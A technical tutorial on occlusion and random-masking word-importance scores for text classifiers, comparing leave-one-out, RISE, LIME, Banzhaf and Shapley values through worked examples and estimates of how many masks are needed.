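# Word Importance from Random Masking: Occlusion Scores for Text Classifiers

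## How masking words gives each word a score

Text classifiers sort texts into fixed classes, such as spam and legitimate email. Many are now neural networks, and people can't tell from reading a network's parameters why it put a text in a particular class. Random masking is one way to find out which words mattered. It repeatedly hides random subsets of the words, runs the classifier on the rest, and compares the outputs with and without each word. The method needs only the classifier's outputs, so it also works on models available only through a paid interface.

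Word scores like these can reveal that a classifier gets the right answers for bad reasons. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) examined a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. Their method, LIME, also hides random words. It attributed the classifier's decision on one post to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

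### What the classifier outputs

A classifier computes one raw number for each class, called a logit, which can be positive or negative and of any size. A function called softmax then turns the logits z₁, …, z_K of K classes into probabilities that add up to 1:

P(class k) = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The predicted class is the one with the highest probability. If the logits are 2 for positive and −1 for negative, the positive class gets a probability of 0.95 and wins. Large language models can do the same job without a dedicated output for each class. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, gave such models a fixed prompt and took the probabilities they assigned to the label words as the next token, rescaled to cover the labels only. (A token is the unit of text a model reads, a word or a piece of one.)

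In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) define attribution as the narrow problem of decomposing one prediction into a contribution from each feature of the input. In a text the features are words, so each word gets an attribution score for how much it pushed the classifier towards or away from a given class on that text. A word's score depends on where it appears, so "funny" may strongly affect the prediction for one review and hardly affect it for the next.

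The user has to decide which output to track. The class label is a crude choice because hiding a few words often leaves it unchanged, which makes every score zero. Probabilities show smaller changes and are easy to read, but they bunch up near 0 and 1. On the log-odds scale, log(P / (1 − P)), a fall from 0.98 to 0.97 is a change of 0.42, while a fall from 0.51 to 0.50 is a change of only 0.04. With two classes, the log-odds are the difference between the two logits. Sarpong and Commey explain the logit, while Ribeiro and colleagues explain the probability. Logits and probabilities can rank the same words differently once they are averaged over different masked texts.

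### Leaving out one word at a time

The most direct way to score a word is to remove it and see what happens. The leave-one-out score of word i is

f(all words) − f(all words except i)

where f is the tracked output. Zhang and colleagues use this score with f set to the probability of the class that the model predicted for the full text. A text of n words costs n + 1 forward passes (a forward pass is one run of the model on one input): one for the full text and one for each word left out.

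A negative score means that the output rises when the word is removed. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) used such scores to find a model's mistakes. They erased single words from sentences in film reviews and measured the output for the correct label, regardless of which label the model had chosen. In their strongest network, "revelatory" had the most negative score. It appeared in a sentence that called a film flat but praised one actress's performance, and erasing it improved the prediction. "Bonehead" also had a negative score, in a sentence that praised "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer".

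Leave-one-out scores words too low when several of them carry the same signal. Suppose a classifier gives "a brilliant, moving, beautiful film" a 0.98 probability of being positive, 0.97 when any one of the three adjectives is missing, and 0.55 when all three are gone. Each adjective scores only 0.01 because the other two keep the probability high, yet removing all three lowers it by 0.43. Sarpong and Commey explain that, in general, removing one part measures what that part adds to the otherwise complete input and ignores every other combination of parts.

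*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) gives the smallest example, a toy network with two inputs whose output stops rising once the inputs add up to 1. When both inputs are 1, setting either to 0 changes nothing, so both score zero, though either alone is enough to produce the full output. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same problem among AI agents. Three agents give the same perfect answer, so any group of one or more earns 14 points and an empty group earns none. Leaving out any one agent therefore lowers the total by 14 − 14 = 0 points.

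The problem also occurs with real inputs. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) reports tests on long visual documents in which the same fact appears more than once. For 41 to 56% of the items, masking the one region marked as the source of the answer left the answer unchanged, so the region was classed as unnecessary, but masking every copy of the fact changed the answer. This range doesn't show how common the failure is, because the experimenters selected the documents instead of sampling them at random, and document pages differ from short classified texts. Reviews also contain repetition, though, since a reviewer who likes a film usually uses more than one positive adjective.

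The remedy is to test each word while many different sets of other words are masked, including sets that contain its substitutes. In the game with three agents, a separate coin flip can decide whether each agent takes part. Whenever agent A takes part, the group earns 14. When A stays out, B and C both stay out a quarter of the time and the group earns nothing, so it earns 10.5 on average. A's score is the difference, 3.5 points, and by symmetry B and C get the same. Random masking makes this comparison for each word.

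### The random-masking procedure

1. Choose the unit. Many models split rare words into several tokens, and hiding one of them leaves a fragment behind. Hiding whole words avoids that. Hiding single tokens gives finer scores, which the user can add up to get word scores. A repeated word needs a decision too: the text version of LIME treats a text as a bag of words, so a word is either present or absent as a whole, whereas scores by position treat each occurrence separately.
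2. Choose the output to track, usually the probability or logit of the class that the model predicts for the full text. Keep to that class throughout, even where the model would put a masked text in another.
3. Draw a mask. Each word survives with the keep probability p, independently of the others. At p = 0.5 this amounts to one coin flip per word.
4. Hide the words that did not survive, run the model and record the output.
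5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are N masks.
6. For each word, average the outputs over the masks that kept it, average the outputs over the masks that hid it, and subtract the second average from the first. The difference is the random-mask score.
7. Rank the words by score.

In pseudocode:

```
words  = split(text)
target = class predicted for the full text

for m = 1 to N:
    keep[m] = for each word: 1 with probability p, else 0
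    out[m]  = model(hide(words, keep[m]))[target]

for each word i:
    score[i] = mean of out[m] over masks with keep[m][i] = 1
             - mean of out[m] over masks with keep[m][i] = 0

sort words by score
```

Every mask contributes to the score of every word, so the method needs N forward passes, plus one to find the target class, however long the text is. Trying all possible masks is impractical for all but the shortest texts, since a text of 20 words has 2²⁰ of them, a little over a million.

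A small case shows the arithmetic. Take the text "a warm funny film" and an invented classifier whose output depends only on the two adjectives. The probability of the positive class is 0.50 with neither of them, 0.80 with "warm" alone, 0.86 with "funny" alone and 0.92 with both. Six masks at p = 0.5 might come out like this:

| Mask | Words kept | P(positive) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a warm film | 0.80 |
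| 2 | funny film | 0.86 |
| 3 | a film | 0.50 |
| 4 | warm funny | 0.92 |
| 5 | a funny | 0.86 |
| 6 | warm | 0.80 |

The outputs average 0.88 for the masks that keep "funny" (2, 4 and 5) and 0.70 for those that remove it (1, 3 and 6), so its score is the difference, 0.18. The next table lists the scores for all four words. For comparison, it also includes the score each word would get from all sixteen possible masks and its leave-one-out score.

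| Word | Mean when kept | Mean when hidden | Score, six masks | Score, all sixteen | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| funny | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| warm | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| a | 0.72 | 0.86 | −0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| film | 0.72 | 0.86 | −0.14 | 0 | 0 |

Six masks put the adjectives in the right order, but they also give −0.14 to two words that have no effect at all. "A" and "film" happened to survive together in mask 3, the only mask without an adjective, and to be missing together from mask 4, the only one with both. Over all sixteen masks such accidents cancel out. The full set also credits each adjective with more than leave-one-out does, because half of the masks hide the other one. (The average over all subsets at p = 0.5 is known in game theory as the Banzhaf value. The better-known Shapley value weights the subsets differently.)

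The subtraction in step 6 is easy to skip. RISE, the method for images from which this procedure descends, does without it: Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, define the importance of a pixel as the expected output over the masks that keep it. When the mask keeps or hides each part independently, the overall mean output is p × (mean when kept) + (1 − p) × (mean when hidden). It follows that

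mean when kept = overall mean + (1 − p) × random-mask score

so with exact averages both versions rank the words identically. The version without subtraction adds the same constant to every word, however, and on text that constant can swamp the differences. The makers of DIANNA, an open-source library of explanation methods, ran RISE on a sentiment classifier in a notebook that they describe as work in progress, DIANNA's *Interpreting a movie review sentiment model with RISE*. In "A delectable and intriguing thriller filled with surprises", every word scored between 0.70 and 0.87 for the positive class, "and" and the full stop included. The notebook concludes that all words contribute positively. Most of each number is probably just the classifier's average output on masked versions of the review.

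Results in the same notebook suggest a further weakness in RISE's formula, which divides by the expected number of masks that keep a part instead of the actual number. With 1,000 masks and a keep probability of 0.2, a word is kept about 200 times, give or take 13, and that variation alone moves a score near 0.75 by about 0.05. In the notebook, "A" outscored "delectable", 0.82 to 0.75. The scores of "delectable" for the positive and negative classes add up to 0.88, although the two class probabilities add up to 1 on every masked text. Dividing by the actual counts, as the pseudocode above does, removes this source of error.

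The user can choose the keep probability, p. The higher p is, the more of the text remains after masking. DIANNA can also set p automatically for each text. In the notebook, it set p to 0.2 for the thriller review and to 0.5 for a review of only five tokens.

### Ways to hide a word

The "hide" step in the pseudocode can be done in several ways, and this choice is separate from how the masks are drawn. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) compares five of the options below, all except the unknown-word and padding tokens.

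- **Deletion** cuts the word out, so that the text gets shorter and the later words move up. Hase and colleagues call it "slice out".
- **The mask token** is a placeholder that BERT and similar models learned in training, where it stood for words they had to guess. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) uses a placeholder of this kind for language models and gives the example of replacing "green" in "He is a green hand".
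- **The unknown-word token** is the stand-in that a model's vocabulary reserves for words it lacks. The sentiment classifier in the DIANNA notebook receives it in place of any word outside its list.
- **The padding token** is filler that brings short texts up to a required length. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a course page on attribution, describes padding as a baseline that represents "no information".
- **Attention blocking** leaves the word in the sequence but stops every other position from drawing on it. Attention is the mechanism by which a transformer, the kind of network behind BERT and today's language models, passes information between words. As *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) points out, blocking it keeps the remaining tokens in their positions and makes it unnecessary to split the text into tokens again.
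- **A zero vector** can replace the word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model.
- **Marginalising** fills the gap with words that a second model, such as BERT, considers plausible there, and averages the classifier's predictions over the fillings according to their likelihood.

Some researchers combine methods instead of choosing one. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) averages its results over deletion, attention blocking and the mask token.

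### Word dropout and Monte Carlo dropout

Removing random words from an input is sometimes called word dropout, which is easy to confuse with ordinary dropout, a training method. Ordinary dropout switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step so that the network cannot rely too much on a few of them. Li and colleagues saw this effect when they erased single dimensions of word vectors and found that importance was spread more evenly across the dimensions in models trained with dropout.

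Monte Carlo dropout continues to switch units off at random after training has ended. The user runs the same complete text through the network many times, with different units off each time, and takes the spread of the outputs as a measure of how uncertain the prediction is. Random masking also uses many randomised forward passes, but it randomises the text instead of the network, and it produces a score for each word instead of an uncertainty measure for the whole prediction.

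Anyone computing random-mask scores should turn off the network's own dropout. Otherwise, the same masked text gives a different output on every run, which adds noise to every average.

### From grey squares to random masks

The idea came from image recognition. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, tested whether an image classifier located the object in a picture or relied on its surroundings. They moved a grey square across the picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. If the ball was still visible, the classifier predicted "tennis ball" instead. This technique, called occlusion, is leave-one-out applied to patches of an image instead of words. Li and colleagues applied the same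 principle to text in 2016 by erasing words one at a time.

LIME, from the same year, hides many parts at once. For each sample, Ribeiro and colleagues randomly choose how many words to keep and then which ones, so the number of words kept varies more than it would with a coin flip for each word. They fit a linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to samples close to the full text, and use its coefficients as the scores. With 5,000 samples, explaining one prediction of a model with 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop.

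RISE replaced the fitted model with plain averages in 2018. It was applied to images, where hiding pixels independently would require a very large number of samples, and slight changes in pixel values can swing a classifier's output. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore drew small, coarse masks, enlarged them to the size of the image with soft edges, and shifted each by a random amount. Text does not need these steps because a sentence is already divided into a manageable number of words, so a coin flip can decide whether to hide each one.

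*Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) later sorted 26 explanation methods by three choices: how a method removes parts of the input, which model behaviour it tracks, and how it turns the results into a score. Occlusion and RISE make the same first two choices, since both set the hidden parts to zero and track the prediction. Occlusion then scores a part by how much the prediction drops when only that part is removed, while RISE uses the mean prediction when the part is included. The DIANNA library's text version of RISE, documented in *rise_text*, hides words with the tokenizer's mask token and draws 1,000 masks by default.

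## What the average over random masks measures

A text of n words has 2ⁿ masked versions, counting the full text and the empty one. The classifier produces one output, f(S), for each version, where S is the set of words the mask keeps. Leave-one-out, RISE, the random-mask score, LIME and the Shapley value are all computed from these outputs. For a given way of hiding words, they differ only in how they weight each output, so the weights determine what a score means.

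### The weights behind each score

*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) writes each method as a set of fixed weights. To score word i, the user multiplies every output by its weight and adds the results. The weight depends on whether the mask keeps word i and on k, the number of words it keeps. The table gives the paper's weights, with RISE at a keep probability of 0.5. The last row, for random masks at any keep probability p, follows from a formula that *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2010) proves for cooperative games.

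| Score of word i | Weight if the mask keeps i | Weight if the mask hides i |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 for the full text, otherwise 0 | −1 if only i is missing, otherwise 0 |
| Mean when kept (RISE) | 1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹ | 0 |
| Banzhaf value | 1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹ | −1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹ |
| Shapley value | (k − 1)! (n − k)! / n! | −k! (n − k − 1)! / n! |
| Random-mask score at p | pᵏ⁻¹ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ | −pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁻¹ |

LIME has no row because its weights depend on its settings.

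In every row except RISE's, for any set R of other words, the output for R with word i added and the output for R alone get equal and opposite weights. Each of these scores is therefore an average of differences f(R and i) − f(R), the effect of adding word i to the context R, and the methods differ in how much weight they give each context.

In a text of 20 words, leave-one-out measures a word's effect in one context, with all 19 other words present. The Banzhaf value averages the effect over all contexts with equal weight. Most subsets of the 19 words contain about half of them, so contexts of 6 to 13 words get 94% of the weight. The Shapley value gives each context size, from 0 to 19 words, 5% of the total weight. Nearly complete texts, with at least 17 of the other words, therefore get 15% of the weight in the Shapley value, compared with 0.04% in the Banzhaf value.

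Some properties hold whichever contexts a method uses. A word that never changes the output gets a score of zero from every method in the table except RISE. Two words that have the same effect in every context get the same score. Scores are also linear in the output, so with two classes, a word's score for the log-odds is its score for one logit minus its score for the other.

The weights also determine how much a small change in the model can change a score. In each paired row their absolute values add up to 2, so if no masked output changes by more than 0.01, no score changes by more than 0.02. The methods differ more when Lin and colleagues measure the total change in the outputs by its Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of squares). For 20 words, the list of scores can then change by at most 0.002 times that length with the Banzhaf value, 0.32 times with the Shapley value and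 4.6 times with leave-one-out. Leave-one-out has the largest limit because all its scores depend on only 21 of about a million outputs. Lin and colleagues prove that the Banzhaf value and leave-one-out are the two extremes among semivalues, which *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games* (2016) defines as average effects in which contexts of equal size are equally likely.

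### From coin flips to the Banzhaf value

Both game-theoretic values are older than text classifiers. Lloyd Shapley published his in 1953 as a way to judge what each player can expect from a game, and John Banzhaf proposed his in 1965 to measure the power of voters whose votes carry different weights. With words as players, the formulas are

Banzhaf value of i = Σ [f(R and i) − f(R)] / 2ⁿ⁻¹

Shapley value of i = Σ [f(R and i) − f(R)] × r! (n − 1 − r)! / n!

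where both sums run over all sets R of other words and r is the number of words in R. The Shapley weights have a simple interpretation. If the words of an empty text return one at a time in random order, the Shapley value is the average change in output at the moment word i returns.

The random-mask score approaches the Banzhaf value at p = 0.5, and the proof is short. As the number of masks grows, the average output over the masks that keep word i approaches its expected value, and so does the average over the masks that hide it. Each word's coin flip is independent of the others, so the other words form the same mixture of contexts in both groups. The difference between the two averages is therefore

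Σ P(R) × [f(R and i) − f(R)], with P(R) = pʳ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ʳ

At p = 0.5, every P(R) equals 1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹, which gives the Banzhaf formula. At other values of p, the limit is what Marichal and Mathonet call the weighted Banzhaf index.

The argument depends on each word being kept or masked independently of the others. If p is instead drawn at random between 0 and 1 for each mask, the masks that keep word i tend to have a high p and to keep more of the other words too. Word i's score then includes some of the effect of those other words.

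Fitting a linear model to the masked outputs leads to the same place. Marichal and Mathonet prove that, with independent flips, the random-mask score is also the word's coefficient in the linear model that best fits the outputs, when each masked text counts in proportion to its probability. With unlimited masks, subtracting averages and running a regression therefore give identical scores. In Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, the same kind of fit produces the other scores once the weights change. Equal weight on every subset gives Banzhaf values, and weight only on the full text and the texts with one word missing gives leave-one-out scores. Shapley values come from the weights

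(n − 1) / (C(n, k) × k × (n − k))

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from n. KernelSHAP, a method that estimates Shapley values from randomly masked texts, uses these weights. They are infinite for the full and the empty text, so the fitted model must match both of those outputs exactly.

### Three words of praise and a neutral noun

Take the text "witty tender gripping film" and an invented classifier that treats the three words of praise as interchangeable and ignores "film". The probability of the positive class depends only on how many words of praise remain:

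| Praise words kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(positive) | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

Adding "witty" raises the output by 0.40 if neither of the other two is there, by 0.04 if one is, and by 0.02 if both are. Leave-one-out takes the last of these numbers. With coin flips, the other two are both missing a quarter of the time, one of them remains half of the time, and both remain a quarter of the time, so the Banzhaf value is

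0.40 / 4 + 0.04 / 2 + 0.02 / 4 = 0.125

The Shapley value gives each number of remaining praise words the same weight:

(0.40 + 0.04 + 0.02) / 3 = 0.153

"Film" can be present or missing without affecting any of this.

| Score | Each praise word | "film" | Sum over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.02 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Banzhaf | 0.125 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Shapley | 0.153 | 0 | 0.46 |
| RISE | 0.935 | 0.8725 | 3.68 |

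RISE's score for "film" is just the average output over all masks. RISE ranks the words correctly, but its scores have no natural zero.

Only the Shapley values add up to 0.46, the difference between the output for the full text and the output for the empty one. Game theorists call this property efficiency. Covert and colleagues consider the Shapley value the most complete summary partly because efficiency lets the user read the scores as shares of the prediction. Banzhaf values can't be read this way, because they add up to only 0.375 here and can exceed the total in other texts.

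The Banzhaf value has a different property that suits text. Covert and colleagues call it 2-efficiency, and it means that if two players merge into one, the merged player's value is the sum of their separate values. For example, a model might split "gripping" into two tokens. At p = 0.5, with enough masks, the two token scores add up to the score the whole word would get if the masks always kept or hid both tokens together. Shapley values do not guarantee this, and neither do random masks at any other p.

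The rule holds only for pairs. Hiding "witty" and "tender" as a unit gives 0.25, the sum of their separate scores of 0.125 each. Hiding all three words of praise as a unit gives 0.46, which is more than the sum of their separate scores, 0.375. The sum of the token scores can differ from the score of the unit for words that split into three or more tokens and for whole phrases.

### How the keep probability changes the answer

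At a keep probability of p, the contexts for "witty" have different chances. The other two praise words are both missing with probability (1 − p)², one of them remains with probability 2p(1 − p), and both remain with probability p². The random-mask score becomes

s(p) = 0.40 (1 − p)² + 0.04 × 2p(1 − p) + 0.02 p² = 0.40 − 0.72p + 0.34p²

| Keep probability | near 0 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.85 | near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
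| Score of each praise word | 0.40 | 0.300 | 0.125 | 0.034 | 0.02 |

The same word in the same text scores nearly nine times as high at p = 0.15 as at p = 0.85. Scores at different values of p are all correct, but they measure different things. When p is near 1, the score is close to leave-one-out and measures how much the word matters when almost everything else is still there. As p falls toward 0, the score approaches the effect of adding the word to an empty text, which is how much the word matters on its own.

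Changing p can also change how the words rank. Suppose the text also contained "slow", which lowered the output by 0.10 in every context. Its score would be −0.10 at every p. By absolute size, "witty" would rank above "slow" at p = 0.5 and well below it at p = 0.85. Sarpong and Commey argue that researchers should report such choices with the scores, because every attribution method makes assumptions. The choice matters when software picks p automatically, as DIANNA can, because scores computed at different values of p are not comparable. In the example, each praise word scores 0.27 at p = 0.2 and 0.125 at p = 0.5.

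A single function ties the scores at different p together. Give each word its own keep probability and let F(p₁, …, pₙ) be the expected output over random masks. Game theorists call F the multilinear extension, and Marichal and Mathonet credit Guillermo Owen with reading it as an expected value. Splitting the masks by whether they keep word i gives

F = pᵢ × (mean output when kept) + (1 − pᵢ) × (mean output when hidden)

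Neither mean depends on pᵢ, so F is linear in pᵢ, and its slope is the difference between the two means. The random-mask score of word i is therefore the derivative of the expected output with respect to that word's keep probability. Computing it only requires running the classifier on masked texts. Gradient scores instead differentiate with respect to the word's embedding.

Averaging s(p) over all p from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley value, because the average of pʳ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ʳ over that range is r! (n − 1 − r)! / n!, exactly the Shapley weight. In the example,

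0.40 − 0.72 / 2 + 0.34 / 3 = 0.153

Efficiency follows from the same reasoning. If every word has the same keep probability p, then as p rises from 0 to 1, the expected output goes from f(empty text) to f(full text), and its slope at each p is the sum of the words' scores at that p. Averaged over p, the scores therefore sum to f(full text) − f(empty text), which is 0.46 in the example.

This works only if all the words in a mask share the same p. Marichal and Mathonet show that if every word draws its own p independently, the average is the Banzhaf value again, because each word then has an overall chance of one half of being masked.

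To estimate Shapley values, a user can compute random-mask scores at several values of p and then average the scores. Pooling all the masks first and then subtracting the averages gives a wrong answer. For example, if p is uniform between 0 and 1, pooling would give "film" a score of 0.14, because the masks that keep it also keep more words of praise.

### "Not good" and the limits of one number per word

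Suppose a classifier gives a text a 0.5 probability of being positive with neither "not" nor "good", 0.9 with only "good", 0.4 with only "not", and 0.1 with both. Adding "good" raises the probability by 0.4 when "not" is absent and lowers it by 0.3 when "not" is present.

| Score | "good" | "not" |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| Banzhaf (and Shapley) | +0.05 | −0.45 |

With two words, the Banzhaf and Shapley values are always equal. Removing "good" from "not good" makes the text less negative, so the leave-one-out score of −0.3 is correct, but a reader could wrongly conclude from it that the classifier treats "good" as a negative word. The Banzhaf value of +0.05 is also misleading because it makes "good" look unimportant. The word moves the output by at least 0.3 with or without "not", but the two effects have opposite signs and nearly cancel in the average.

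The keep probability p determines which effect is larger. The score of "good" is 0.4 − 0.7p, so it is positive when p is below about 0.57 and negative when p is above it. Two users who chose 0.5 and 0.6 would get scores with opposite signs.

The missing information is the interaction between the two words. Marichal and Mathonet define it, for a given context, as

f(both) − f(only the first) − f(only the second) + f(neither)

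and average it over contexts in the same way as the single-word scores. Here it is 0.1 − 0.9 − 0.4 + 0.5 = −0.7, larger than either Banzhaf value. No extra forward passes are necessary to estimate it. The user sorts the existing masks into four groups, according to which of the two words they keep, and combines the four average outputs in the same way. Each group holds only about a quarter of the masks at p = 0.5, however, and a text of 20 words has 190 pairs.

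Negative interactions can have different causes. Two of the praise words in the earlier example have a Banzhaf interaction of −0.19 because each makes the other redundant. The interaction between "not" and "good" is also negative, but because "not" reverses the effect of "good". Telling these cases apart requires the four averages used to compute the interaction.

Positive and negative interactions between two words can also cancel in the average. Marichal and Mathonet give the example of a majority vote among three players. The text equivalent would be a classifier that answers "positive" whenever at least two of three words are present. If the third word is missing, both of the others are needed for a "positive" answer, and their interaction is +1. If the third word is present, either of the others is enough, and their interaction is −1. At p = 0.5 the average is 0, even though the effect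 of each word depends on the others.

The single-word scores are the coefficients of the best linear model, so a quick way to check how much they leave out is to calculate the share of the variance in the masked outputs that this model explains. At p = 0.5, Marichal and Mathonet's formula for this share reduces to the sum of the squared scores divided by four times the variance of the outputs. The share is 63% for "not good" and 58% for the three words of praise. For the three words of praise, the linear model predicts an impossible probability of 1.06 for the full text. The true outputs flatten out after the first word of praise, and a sum of word scores cannot reproduce that.

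### What LIME's coefficients converge to

Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, work out what LIME's default version for text computes, apart from an optional step that restricts the explanation to a few words. For a text with d distinct words, LIME goes through these steps:

1. Draw a number s between 1 and d, each equally likely, and delete s randomly chosen words wherever they occur in the text.
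2. Record the classifier's probability for the class in question.
3. Give the sample the weight exp(−D² / 2ν²), where D = 1 − √(share of distinct words kept) and ν is the bandwidth.
4. After 5,000 samples, fit a weighted linear model and report its coefficients as the scores.

The fit also slightly penalizes large coefficients, but Mardaoui and Garreau show that this penalty is negligible with so many samples and a few dozen words.

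LIME's documentation lists a default kernel width of 25. Mardaoui and Garreau point out that the code multiplies the distance D by 100, so the default in their formula is ν = 0.25. At that width, a sample that has lost a tenth of its words gets a weight of 0.98, one that has lost half gets 0.50, and one that has lost nine tenths gets 0.02.

As the number of samples grows, the coefficients approach fixed values, for which Mardaoui and Garreau derive exact formulas. These values are sensible in simple cases. If the classifier only checks whether one word is present, that word gets a coefficient of 1 and all others get 0. The paper also studies a classifier that returns 1 if a review contains "food" or both "about" and "everything". All three words get clearly positive coefficients, with "food" the largest, and the remaining words get coefficients near zero. In 100 runs of LIME on a Yelp review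 with 35 distinct words, the coefficients matched the formulas.

Mardaoui and Garreau consider a linear classifier that multiplies each word's TF-IDF value (its count in the text, scaled up if the word is rare elsewhere) by a fixed number and adds up the products. LIME's coefficient for a word is then about 1.36 times what the word contributes to the output for the full text. The coefficient is larger because the classifier rescales each text's values to a fixed overall length, so removing some words increases the values of the rest. This affects all words about equally and leaves their order intact. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) extends the analysis to a neural network with a single attention layer, again expressing LIME's coefficients directly in terms of the model's parameters.

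In a long text in which only a few words matter, the general formula takes a form that makes comparison easy. A word's coefficient, minus that of a word without any effect, approaches a weighted average of the word's random-mask scores s(p) over all p from 0 to 1. The weight at each p is

p (1 − p) × exp(−(1 − √p)² / 2ν²)

The factor p(1 − p) arises because samples that keep nearly all words, or nearly none, give little information about any single word. The exponential is LIME's sample weight, which is larger for samples that keep more words. The Shapley value is the same kind of average with equal weight on every p, while the Banzhaf value uses only p = 0.5.

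Lin and colleagues compared weight matrices and found LIME close to the Banzhaf value at its default settings, but their calculation differs from LIME's text version in two ways. First, it sets the squared kernel width to 25 and does not multiply the distance by 100, so the sample weights are nearly equal, between 0.96 and 1. Second, it counts every subset of words equally before applying those weights, whereas the text version makes every number of deletions equally likely. Counting subsets equally amounts to coin flips at p = 0.5, and in a long text nearly all subsets keep about half the words. Drawing the number of deletions uniformly spreads the samples over the whole range of p.

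The measure of closeness was also lenient. It is the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) of the difference between the two matrices. For 20 words the Banzhaf matrix itself has a norm of only 0.009, so any method that spreads its weight thinly over the subsets will look close to it.

The next table applies the long-text formula to the examples. Adding neutral words to a text does not change the first three rows.

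| Score | Praise word | "good" after "not" | "food" | "about" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.02 | −0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Banzhaf | 0.125 | +0.05 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Shapley | 0.153 | +0.05 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| LIME, very large bandwidth | 0.142 | +0.05 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| LIME, default bandwidth | 0.091 | −0.04 | 0.57 | 0.20 |

LIME's match with the Banzhaf value does not hold for text. A very large bandwidth makes all sample weights equal, as Lin and colleagues nearly assumed, and LIME's scores for the praise word, "food" and "about" then lie between the Banzhaf and Shapley values. At the default bandwidth, they are closer to random-mask scores at a keep probability of about 0.6. The order of the words often stays the same, as it does for "food" and "about", but the sizes of the scores change, and the score for "good" also changes sign.

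Mardaoui and Garreau observed such a reversal in a real run, where the coefficient of the word "came" in one document was negative at bandwidths near 0.1 and positive above 0.2. In the "not good" example, the coefficient of "good" also changes from negative to positive as the bandwidth increases, at about 0.38. With a narrow bandwidth, most of the weight falls on nearly complete texts, where "not" is usually still present, while a wide bandwidth also gives weight to many short texts without it.

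ELI5, a Python library with its own implementation of LIME, warns users that changing the size of the neighbourhood can produce opposite explanations. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth and find the default unsatisfactory in many respects. Choosing the keep probability p for a random-mask score raises the same problem, but the problem is easier to see because p is the expected share of the text that each mask keeps. Computing the scores at two or three values of p shows which words' scores keep the same sign and which change sign depending on how much of the text remains.

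## How many masks the statistics call for

With six masks, "a" and "film" each scored −0.14, although neither word affects the invented classifier. Such errors shrink as the number of masks grows, at a rate that is easy to calculate. A user can use the same calculation to work out how many masks are needed to rank two words reliably.

### The standard error of a score

At a keep probability of 0.5, about half of the N masks keep a given word and half hide it. Let s be the standard deviation of the outputs across masks. An average of N/2 outputs then has a variance of about 2s²/N. The score is the difference between two such averages, and they come from separate masks, so their variances add up to 4s²/N:

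standard error of a score ≈ 2s / √N

(For large N, the exact variance is slightly smaller, (4s² − score²)/N.) In "a warm funny film", s is 0.16, so with six masks the standard error is 0.13, and −0.14 can easily arise by chance.

Estimating s takes no extra forward passes, because s is the spread of the outputs the user has already recorded. If those outputs are probabilities, s can't exceed 0.5. If the model's answers vary from run to run, that variation adds to s. At other keep probabilities p, the standard error is s / √(N p(1 − p)), so for the same s and the same standard error, p = 0.2 requires 56% more masks than p = 0.5.

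A ranking depends on differences between scores. Let f(i) be the average output over the masks that keep word i but not word j, f(j) the reverse, f(both) the average when both remain and f(neither) the average when both are missing. At p = 0.5, the score of i is half of f(i) − f(neither) plus half of f(both) − f(j). Subtracting the matching expression for j leaves

score of i − score of j = f(i) − f(j)

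The masks that keep both words or neither drop out. Each of the two remaining groups contains about N/4 masks, so the variance of the difference is 8s²/N and its standard error is s√(8/N). For a gap between two words to equal two standard errors, the user needs

N = 32s² / gap²

| Gap between two scores | Masks if s = 0.3 | Masks if s = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 72 | 18 |
| 0.10 | 288 | 72 |
| 0.05 | 1,152 | 288 |
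| 0.02 | 7,200 | 1,800 |
| 0.01 | 28,800 | 7,200 |

At these numbers, a single run puts the two words in the wrong order about 2% of the time. A formal test would also miss the difference in about half of runs, because the observed gap is as likely to fall below the true one as above it. Raising the chance of detection to 90% takes about 2.6 times as many masks, or 3,000 for a gap of 0.05.

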